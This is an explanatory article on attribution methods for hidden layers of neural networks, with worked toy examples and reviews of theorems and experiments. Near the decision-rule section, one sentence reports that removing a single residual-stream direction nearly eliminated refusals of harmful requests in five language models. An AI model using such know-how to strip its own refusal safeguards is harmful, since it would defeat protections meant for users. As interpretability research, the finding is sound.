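# Latent-space attribution: explaining a network's hidden representations and not only its output score

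## What attribution is, and three ways to apply it to hidden layers

Attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network computed on a particular input. An attribution method takes one number that the network produced, such as the "cat" score for a photograph, and divides it among the things that contributed to it. Most methods divide the number among the parts of the input, and for a photograph they usually display the result as a heatmap over the pixels. Latent-space attribution extends this to the layers between input and output. A layer's latent space is the space of vectors that the layer can produce. As Schwalbe (2022) points out in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, heatmaps of the input give no insight into how a network encodes information in its latent spaces.

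### Layers, activations and the output score

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as input. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies these values by its own weights, learned in training, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. The next layer does the same with these activations, and the last layer produces one output score for each class. The vector of activations at an intermediate layer is the hidden representation of the image at that layer.

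A small example network has three input pixels, two hidden neurons and a single "cat" score. The pixel values are 1, 2 and 1. Neuron A adds the first two pixels, so its activation is 3. Neuron B subtracts the third pixel from the second, so its activation is 1. The output score is 2A − B = 5.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a score for every token that could come next. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update to it. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as

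$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the update from layer $k$'s attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the update from a small network that works on each position separately. The stream at any depth is the sum of contributions from earlier components, apart from a rescaling step that the formula leaves out. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the output score of a token is the product $h^\top W_y$ of the final hidden vector $h$ and a fixed vector $W_y$ for that token.

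### Four ways to explain a in terms of b

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, write attribution as $\mathcal{E}(a, b)$, meaning "explain a in terms of b". The explanation target $a$ is a single number, which is divided among the items in the list $b$. In ordinary attribution, $a$ is the output score and $b$ is the pixels, but a hidden unit can also serve as $a$ or be one of the items in $b$. Four basic methods are used to calculate each item's share.

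Gradient times input takes the least computation. It multiplies each feature's value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the target changes when that feature changes slightly: $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial F / \partial x_i$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the multiplication with two investments. After ten years the first returns 1.05 times the stake and the second returns 10 times. These rates are the gradients, and they show where to put the next dollar. But an investor who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 came from the first. Gradient times input likewise measures how much each feature contributed to the target. In the three-pixel network the gradients are 2, 1 and 1, and the pixels score 2, 2 and 1.

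A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, which can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-input network that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input assigns nothing to the only input there is. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

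$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Along the line from $x' = 0$ to the input, the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the input receives the full score of 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score and pass it down one layer at a time. Each neuron $k$ hands its score $R_k$ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them sent:

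$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_j a_j w_{jk}} R_k$$

where $a_i$ is an activation and $w_{ik}$ a weight. In the three-pixel network, neuron A receives 6 and neuron B receives −1. A's 6 goes to the first two pixels as 2 and 4. B's −1 becomes −2 for the second pixel and +1 for the third, which had been holding B down. The totals are again 2, 2 and 1. That is no accident: Ancona and colleagues proved that a common variant of LRP equals gradient times input whenever ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity. Other LRP rules depart from it on purpose.

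Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's earnings. To apply it to a network, we add the features one at a time in every possible order and average the change in score that each feature makes. The third pixel of the small network raises the score by 1 if the second is already present, which happens in half of the orders, and by nothing otherwise, so it gets ½. The three pixels get 2, 2½ and ½. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proves that only Shapley values combine three properties. The scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same.

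Shapley values require a lot of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and a single ordering of them takes 10,000 runs of the network. Integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 runs. In practice, users sample a few orderings or score patches of the image instead of pixels when they compute Shapley values.

### Baseline, completeness and linearity

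The reference input $x'$, called the baseline, represents the absence of whatever the method is scoring. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision and an all-zero vector for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other options, including the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, even if the classifier depends on an animal's black fur. Choosing a baseline is harder for hidden layers, since it is less obvious what an "absent" activation would be.

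Completeness means that the scores add up to the number being explained minus its value at the baseline: $\sum_i R_i = F(x) - F(x')$. The literature on LRP calls this conservation, and other authors call it efficiency or summation to delta. It constrains only the total, so a complete method can still divide that total badly. Bach and colleagues construct a complete rule that divides a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The rule gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against it. Sensible methods can also be complete and still give different scores, as the two sets of scores for the three-pixel network show. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it equally.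 Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

Linearity matters most when the target is a hidden vector. An attribution method is linear if, whenever a function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value are all linear. With any of these methods, once you have attributed each neuron in a layer separately, you can compute the attribution of any fixed direction in that layer as a weighted sum of the neurons' attributions.

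None of this shows that one method is correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution rests on assumptions about absence, reference point or redistribution, and that a heatmap means little without them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The three tasks

Hidden layers can appear in $\mathcal{E}(a, b)$ as the thing to explain, as the terms of the explanation, or as a stage in between. Captum, a widely used software library, has separate functions for the first two. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) calls them neuron attribution and layer attribution, to distinguish them from ordinary "primary" attribution.

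Explaining a hidden vector in terms of the input is useful when there is no class score to explain. For example, a phone's photo search can turn each picture into a vector and return the pictures whose vectors are close to the query's. If it returns a car park for a picture of a beach, the owner may want to know which pixels brought the two vectors close together. Any of the four methods can explain a single neuron unchanged. Neuron B's activation of 1, for instance, is the sum of 2 from the second pixel and −1 from the third. A whole vector contains many numbers, so we first have to reduce it to a single target to explain.

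Attribution can explain a network's output in terms of its hidden units instead of its input features. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) describes this as treating a layer's activations as if they were the input features. Suppose a spam filter blocks a genuine invoice. Scores for its hidden units could show that a unit for urgent requests for money contributed far more to the decision than a unit for unfamiliar senders. In the small network, neuron A contributes 6 to the cat score and neuron B contributes −1.

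A joint explanation has one score for each pair of an input feature and a hidden unit. Chormai and colleagues compute it in two steps. They attribute the output to the hidden units, $R_k = \mathcal{E}(y, h)$, and then attribute each unit's score to the pixels, $R_{pk} = \mathcal{E}(R_k, x)$. On a photograph that an image classifier labels "basketball", their method separates four groups of evidence, which they interpret as the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. A pixel on a player's shirt then has a score for what it contributes by way of the outfits. For the three-pixel network the joint explanation is this table:

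| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pixel 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The right-hand column is the ordinary heatmap, and the bottom row is the attribution to hidden units. The heatmap gives pixels 1 and 2 equal attribution, but the full table shows that pixel 2 contributes strongly toward "cat" through one neuron and against it through the other.

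Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, had arrived at such a table earlier by splitting integrated gradients with the chain rule. The score of input $i$ through hidden unit $k$, which they call conductance, is

$$R_{ik} = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k} \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

with both derivatives taken along the line from the baseline to the input. Summing over the units of a layer returns the integrated gradient of the pixel, and summing over pixels gives the importance of the unit. In an image classifier, the joint scores picked out one group of neurons that highlighted glare and another that highlighted red regions, each across several photographs.

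Not every joint explanation adds up in both directions. When Chormai and colleagues use integrated gradients or Shapley values for both steps, the exact calculation takes a great deal of computation, so they replace each unit's score with a linear approximation. The grand total still equals the output score if the network's functions are zero at a zero input. But a pixel's scores no longer sum to its value in the ordinary heatmap, so the table is a separate explanation and not a breakdown of that heatmap.

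### Where the ideas came from

Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman introduced saliency maps, which colour each pixel by the absolute value of its gradient, in a 2014 workshop paper. The maps showed where a classifier was sensitive but could not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. LRP followed in 2015 with signed scores that sum to the network's output, and integrated gradients followed in 2017 with an explicit list of the properties an attribution should have.

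A second line of work studied what hidden layers represent. Schwalbe dates its turning point to 2018, when two methods, TCAV and Net2Vec, tied human concepts such as "striped" to directions in a layer's latent space. Earlier work had mostly looked for concepts in single neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a layer encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap and each neuron helps encode many of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis, since neurons that respond to unrelated things can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every concept.

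Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the overlapping concepts by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a hidden unit that an attribution method can score. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting such directions from language models with billions of parameters.

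## Deciding whether one output score is enough

Attribution to hidden layers requires choosing a layer, choosing which units to score and finding out what those units respond to. Many questions do not need this extra work because an explanation of the output score in terms of the input already answers them. Such an explanation cannot answer other questions, however accurate it is, because networks that compute the score differently can share the same explanation.

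### Two networks with one input map

Networks A and B each have two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, h1 and h2. In A, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. In B, h1 = 2·x1 and h2 = x2 − x1. Both networks output y = h1 + h2, which equals x1 + x2 in both, so they give the same output for every input.

At the input (1, 3) the output is 4. With a baseline of zero, all four attribution methods from the previous section give x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 3, in both networks. The hidden units have different scores: 1 and 3 in A, but 2 and 2 in B. The joint explanations show where the difference comes from:

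| | A: h1 | A: h2 | B: h1 | B: h2 | Total in either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In B, x1 adds 2 to the output through h1 and subtracts 1 through h2. The input map contains only the net effect of 1. As with the three-pixel network, an input's score is the sum of its joint scores over the hidden units:

$$R_p = \sum_k R_{pk}$$

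Different rows can have the same sum, so many joint tables share one input map, and the table cannot be recovered from the map. Chormai and colleagues describe the ordinary map as a "coarse-graining" of the joint explanation. The equation holds for conductance but, as the previous section explained, not for every two-step method.

The difference between A and B matters when someone edits the network. Suppose an engineer sets h2 to zero to remove the influence of x2. In A, the output becomes x1, as intended. In B, the output becomes 2·x1, so the edit also doubles the influence of x1. The engineer could not have predicted this side effect from the input map.

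Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give the general form of the example. A two-layer linear network computes $y = W_2 W_1 x$. Multiply $W_1$ by any invertible matrix $Q$ and compensate by multiplying $W_2$ by its inverse, and the output stays the same:

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

The hidden vector, however, changes from $W_1 x$ to $Q W_1 x$. Network B is network A with

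$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solve the network's task perfectly while making its hidden representations of the training items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

They prove that this freedom remains even when a network has low error on new data or is robust to noisy inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does tie the hidden layer to the task, because it fixes how similar any two inputs look in that layer. Even then, the whole representation can rotate, which changes each neuron's score. The proofs cover only linear networks. A ReLU between the layers rules out most choices of $Q$, but simulations with nonlinear networks followed the same pattern.

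### Implementation invariance

Input scores agree for A and B by design. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, and they propose an axiom, implementation invariance, that an attribution method should always give such networks identical attributions. They argue that attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, and that this definition does not involve the wiring in between. A network with more weights than it needs can compute the same function with two different sets of weights, and training may arrive at either set depending on its random starting point. A radiologist who uses a heatmap to check a diagnosis would not want the heatmap to depend on that starting point.

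Gradients satisfy the axiom because of the chain rule. If $x$ is an input, $y$ the output and $h$ something computed on the way, then

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{dy}{dh}\,\frac{dh}{dx}$$

The rate of change is the same whether we compute it directly or through the intermediate step. Integrated gradients inherits the property, and the Shapley value has it too because its calculation uses only the network's outputs. LRP replaces gradients with ratios of finite amounts, and for these the chain rule does not hold in general. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the failure with two networks that differ only in where they subtract 1:

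$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks are equal everywhere, since both output zero whenever $x_1$ is below 1. At the input (3, 1) both output 1, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for each. If the constant −1 receives no share of the score, LRP gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. The LRP variant that equals gradient times input does give the constant a share. Its scores are 3 and −1 for both networks, so it is invariant here, but the input scores no longer add up to the output.

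An LRP heatmap varies with the network's wiring, but it doesn't show the network's internals. It gives only one score per input, so a reader who sees scores of 2 and −1 cannot tell what arrangement of units produced them.

Implementation invariance is desirable for questions about the function a network computes. If two networks assign the same risk to every possible scan, then "which part of this scan raised the risk?" should have one answer. But a method that satisfies this axiom cannot show how each network arrived at the risk, because it must give both the same explanation even if their internal computations differ. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network". The same limitation applies when integrated gradients is used to explain a hidden unit's activation in terms of the pixels, because the result depends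 only on the function from pixels to that unit and not on the layers between them.

### Networks that behave alike and compute differently

A and B are toy examples with a handful of weights. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pair of networks with a larger difference, and an experimenter can measure how hard that difference is to detect. Both networks consist of noisy on-off units that all update at once.

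- In the parity network, each of four units reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units compute this correctly between 78% and 85% of the time.
- In the chain, the first unit is a coin flip, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly about 70% of the time.

The experimenter sets unit 1 as the input and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 of the parity network or unit 3 of the chain. In the parity network, the input reaches the output by three routes, through units 2, 3 and 4. The starting state of each of the other units reaches the output by two routes, and these effects cancel. The output is therefore the input plus noise, exactly as in the chain. In both networks the output matches the input with probability 57.8%, whatever the starting state.

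No number of such trials can distinguish the two networks. Recording a single interior unit can, because after one update unit 2 depends on three other units in the parity network but on only one in the chain. If the parity network is the real one, recording unit 2 gives odds of 20 to 1 in that network's favour after about 17 trials, even if the sensor is wrong in one trial in ten. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

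The equivalence is exact but holds only at a delay of two updates. An experimenter who also read the outputs after one or three updates could tell the networks apart from their outputs alone. He and colleagues also prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward network that matches it at that delay.

In the same paper, He and colleagues found large internal differences after ordinary training. Pythia-160m is a small language model whose developers released ten training runs that differ only in their random seeds. The researchers tested all ten models on prompts that name two people, repeat one name and stop where the other belongs. If a sentence about Mary and John breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". The models were 91% to 99% accurate. The researchers then looked for the attention heads that carry the answer,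 among the 144 that each model has. Attention heads are the parallel parts of an attention module. The researchers used patching, which meant replacing the outputs of some heads with the outputs those heads produce on a prompt with the opposite answer, and checked whether the model switched to that answer.

They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the switch worked on more than 90% of prompts. By that standard, one head was enough in two of the runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set found had five heads. The internal route can also change during training while performance barely changes. After step 20,000 of one run, accuracy never dropped below 94%, but the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

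These ten models have similar accuracies, but their outputs differ in detail, so they are not strictly functionally equivalent and their input maps may differ too. In practice, the result shows that an analyst can infer little from a good task score about which hidden units a model relies on, and cannot apply the hidden-unit scores from one training run to another.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides a case in which the difference is visible. The paper studies networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, and plotting one hidden neuron's activation at every pixel produces a picture for that neuron as well.

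One of these networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, and the two pictures look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape and to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull become symmetric only at the output. Varying a single weight of the bred network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes to the trained network distort the whole picture.

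Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one concept, such as the shape of a face, in several disconnected places. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other.

Kumar and colleagues present fairly good evidence that the disorder in this network is real. One objection is that individual neurons may be the wrong units to look at, and that rotating each layer would reveal tidy features. They reply that the patchwork contains fine patterns that bear little resemblance to a skull. They also moved the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of units, and the bred skull still changed in meaningful ways while the trained one did not. The evidence about large models is weak, because the comparison covers a few small networks and the bred ones came from an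 unusual search guided by people. Kumar and colleagues describe their work as a position paper and offer the claim about large models only as a hypothesis.

### An impossibility theorem

Even for questions about the function alone, an input map can support fewer conclusions than it seems to. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under three conditions, attribution scores alone may be no better than random guessing at telling a user how the output would respond if one feature changed by a moderate amount. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

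- The method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a function is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, the widely used method based on Shapley values.
- The feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user cares about. A black baseline meets this condition for any pixel that is not nearly black.
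- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of the ways under consideration near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

A feature's attribution score may not show whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output. Suppose a function has one feature, with value 1 and baseline 0. Completeness then requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). The function f(x) = x scores 1 and is rising at x = 1. A function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily through 1 at x = 1, also scores 1, but increasing the feature from there lowers its output. The score depends on the function's value at the baseline, which can change without changing the function near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any score, a rich enough class of models contains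 one that has both.

They state the main theorem as a limit on tests. Suppose the user sees only the scores and must say whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all rising models, that the user correctly answers "rises". Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all falling models, that the user correctly answers "falls". Then

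$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who flips a coin gets one half on both and already reaches this limit.

Unless more is known about the model, the theorem rules out two common inferences: that increasing a feature with a positive score increases the output, and that a feature with a score near zero has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of the second inference, an analysis of clinical trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

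The theorem concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, so such inferences may still be correct for a particular trained network. For linear models, most methods recover the correct behaviour exactly, and for sufficiently small changes the plain gradient is reliable. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the result follows from very general assumptions and is partly due to completeness itself. They prove that any complete, linear method that gives zero to features with no effect must equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a continuity condition, the bound on that remainder shrinks as the function becomes less curved. How far to trust the scores therefore depends on how close to linear the model is between the baseline and the input, which users rarely measure. *The Attribution Impossibility*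 (2026) separately proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated.

Experiments suggest that the problem is common in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attribution scores to predict whether the output would rise or fall with a feature and whether it was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

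The theorem also applies to hidden layers, because it covers any function from a sufficiently rich class, and a hidden unit's activation is a function of the input. If integrated gradients gives a pixel a positive score for a hidden unit, brightening the pixel may still lower that unit's activation. The theorem applies equally when the features are hidden units and the function is the rest of the network. The last hidden layer is often an exception. In many networks, including A and B, the output score is a linear function of that layer, so a unit's score does predict how the output changes when the unit changes. This is not guaranteed at earlier layers.

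### Running the model instead

A question about how the output would respond to a different input has a direct answer: change the input and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works under one assumption, a known limit L on how fast the output can change. To find out whether a feature matters, the user draws n random values of it within a range δ, runs the model on each and reports an effect if any output moves by more than ε. This test never reports an effect that is not there, and it detects a real one with probability of at least

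$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs are enough to detect the effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels under a watermark, the same accuracy takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is practical for most image classifiers, and it doesn't require a baseline, an attribution method or access to the hidden layers.

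Repeated runs can be misleading because an image with altered pixels may look like nothing the network saw in training, and the network's output may change for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues describe this problem in tests of attribution methods. Realistic edits help, such as removing a watermark with a photo editor instead of painting it black. Since A and B have the same output for every input, no set of runs can distinguish them.

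### When the output score is the wrong number

Sometimes one score is not enough because the prediction is not a single number. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, study networks that predict directions, such as where a person is looking. The network outputs a vector, and a fixed final step, the decoder, keeps its direction and discards its length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same prediction. Explanations commonly target the sum of the coordinates, which is 7 for the first vector and 14 for the second. An input that only lengthens the vector then gets credit even though it has no effect on the prediction. In synthetic images where one half could affect only the length, standard attribution assigned up to 72% of its total score to that half.

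A target that ignores length can also miss changes in direction. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that every smooth single-number summary of a direction has at least two points where small turns barely change it. For example, the coordinate sum of a two-dimensional vector is largest when the vector points along the diagonal, so small turns near the diagonal have little effect on the sum. They instead attribute the change in the decoded direction itself, which can take one backward pass for each coordinate.

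They tested the remedy on photographs of objects by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the predicted orientation moved. It moved 14.1 degrees further on average with the new target than with the coordinate sum, so the pixels ranked highest under the new target had more influence on the prediction. A single number that ignored length did almost no better than the sum. Results were mixed on a second task, predicting the time of day from pictures of plants. How well the remedy works therefore depends on the task, but none of these problems requires explaining the network in terms of its hidden units.

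### A decision rule

Before choosing a method, ask whether networks A and B would have the same answer to the question.

- "What would the output be if x1 were 2?" has the same answer for both. Run the model on the changed input.
- "How much of the output came from x2?" also has one answer. An input map is enough, provided that its target is the prediction the question is about and that nobody uses the scores to forecast the effect of a change.
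- "Through which unit does x1 act?" and "What happens if we remove h2?" have different answers for A and B. These questions need the hidden layer.

Counting a chatbot's refusals shows how often it refuses harmful requests, but testing whether those refusals depend on a single direction in the residual stream requires examining its internals. He et al. ran this test on five language models by removing one such direction from each, and refusals of harmful requests fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. An explanation in terms of hidden units still needs its own checks, because several different internal explanations can fit the same network.

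## Explaining a whole hidden vector in terms of the input

To find out which pixels produced a hidden vector, an analyst must first choose an explanation target, a function that turns the vector's hundreds of coordinates into one number.

Choosing which output of a classifier to explain is easy because every output has a label. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, give the example of a model that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor can ask about either risk, or about the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment. The coordinates of a hidden vector usually have no such meaning. Many encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector for later use, learn without labels. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) describes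 one such encoder, which finds similar CT scans of the liver.

Below, $h(x)$ is the hidden vector of the input $x$, and $g(z)$ is the target as a function of an input $z$ that can vary around $x$.

### A single coordinate

The simplest target is one coordinate of the vector, $g(z) = h_k(z)$. But in network B of the previous section, x1 raises the first coordinate and lowers the second, so neither coordinate's explanation describes the vector as a whole.

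Explaining each coordinate separately gives 512 explanations for a 512-coordinate vector, and the coordinates may be arbitrary. Rotating the hidden space changes all the coordinates but preserves every distance and angle between representations. Explaining a single coordinate is useful only if someone already knows what it represents. Its heatmap can be hard to interpret even in autoencoders trained to give each coordinate its own meaning.

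### The inner product with the vector itself

Crabbé and van der Schaar combine the explanations of all coordinates and weight each by the coordinate's value. If $R_i(h_k)$ is the score of input feature $i$ for coordinate $k$, their label-free importance is

$$b_i = \sum_k h_k(x)\, R_i(h_k)$$

Strongly active neurons count most, and a neuron at zero adds nothing. If the attribution method is linear, a single attribution is enough. Its target is the inner product of the example's own vector with the vector of the varying input:

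$$g_x(z) = \langle h(x), h(z) \rangle = \sum_k h_k(x)\, h_k(z)$$

The first factor stays frozen at the example, and the method differentiates only the second.

If the underlying method is complete, the scores add up to the squared length of the vector, less a constant. The first line below is completeness, and the second inserts the definition of $g_x$:

$$\sum_i b_i = g_x(x) - g_x(x')$$

$$\phantom{\sum_i b_i} = \|h(x)\|^2 - \langle h(x), h(x') \rangle$$

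The last term is zero whenever the baseline $x'$ has a hidden vector of zero.

Networks A and B have identical outputs and identical input maps, but this target gives them different attributions. At (1, 3), network A has the hidden vector (1, 3), so the target is $z_1 + 3z_2$. Its gradients are 1 and 3, and gradient times input gives scores of (1, 9), which sum to 10. Network B has the hidden vector (2, 2), so the target is $2 \cdot 2z_1 + 2(z_2 - z_1) = 2z_1 + 2z_2$. The scores are (2, 6), which sum to 8. The first input accounts for a tenth of the total in A and a quarter in B.

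Two networks can compute different hidden units and still get the same scores with this target. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that rotating the hidden space leaves the scores unchanged, because a rotation preserves inner products. They count this as an advantage, since the axes had no meaning in the first place. But a network whose hidden vector is A's rotated by 45 degrees also scores (1, 9), although each of its units computes something different. The scores do depend on the hidden vector's length. Doubling A's hidden units and halving the weights that follow them leaves the output unchanged but quadruples the scores to (4, 36).

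Because inactive neurons have zero weight, the scores also omit whatever kept them inactive. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and outputs zero because x2 is large. That zero may matter to later layers, but x2 gets no credit for it.

### Tests of label-free importance

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the scores on three encoders:

- a denoising autoencoder for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a hidden vector of only four numbers
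- an autoencoder for ECG5000, a dataset of single heartbeats recorded at 140 time steps, which learned from normal heartbeats and met only abnormal ones in the test
- a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, trained with SimCLR, a method that teaches an encoder to give two altered copies of a photograph similar vectors.

They replaced the highest-scoring features with a baseline and measured the latent shift, the distance the hidden vector moved. The baseline was black for the digits, the average normal heartbeat for the ECGs and a blurred copy for the photographs. In all three encoders, the vector moved sharply when they replaced the first few features and more slowly after that. Replacing the highest-scoring features moved it much further than replacing random ones. Integrated gradients produced the largest shifts.

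Outperforming randomly chosen pixels is an easy test on MNIST, because most pixels are already black and replacing them with black does nothing. Crabbé and van der Schaar also ran a test on the digits that is more informative about features the encoder could use. They removed the top-ranked pixels from the dataset and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, so the altered images resembled its training data. Error rose more than when they removed random pixels.

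They also used the scores to compare encoders. Four networks with the same encoder architecture learned different tasks on MNIST: rebuilding a digit, removing noise from it, filling in missing pixels and classifying it. For each pair, they computed the correlation between the two networks' heatmaps of the same images:

| | Rebuilding | Denoising | Filling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | .39 | | |
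| Filling in | .31 | .32 | |
| Classifying | .44 | .40 | .32 |

Correlations of .31 to .44 are moderate, and Crabbé and van der Schaar note that the places where two people look in an image correlate about as well. Although the classifier was trained with labels, its heatmaps differed from the others no more than the others differed from each other. They conclude that representations from different tasks are not interchangeable. But the table has no entry for two networks that learned the same task from different random starting points, so we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement is due to the task.

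### Cosine similarity

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, had proposed a target that ignores length. It is the cosine of the angle between the original vector and the vector of an altered input:

$$g_x(z) = \frac{\langle h(x), h(z) \rangle}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(z)\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Wickstrøm and colleagues cite evidence that most of a vector's meaning is in its direction, and note that the training objectives of many encoders include a cosine. The cosine also has no settings to tune, which helps when there are no labels to tune them on.

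Gradient times input cannot explain this target. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the original input, so its gradient there is zero and every feature scores zero. RELAX hides parts of the image instead. It multiplies the image by a random mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1, computes the cosine, and averages over many masks:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_M\left[\, g_x(x \odot M)\, M_i \,\right]$$

A pixel scores highly if the vector tends to keep its direction when the masks leave that pixel visible. The masks start as coarse grids of zeros and ones, which the method enlarges to the size of the image and smooths, so they hide regions rather than scattered pixels.

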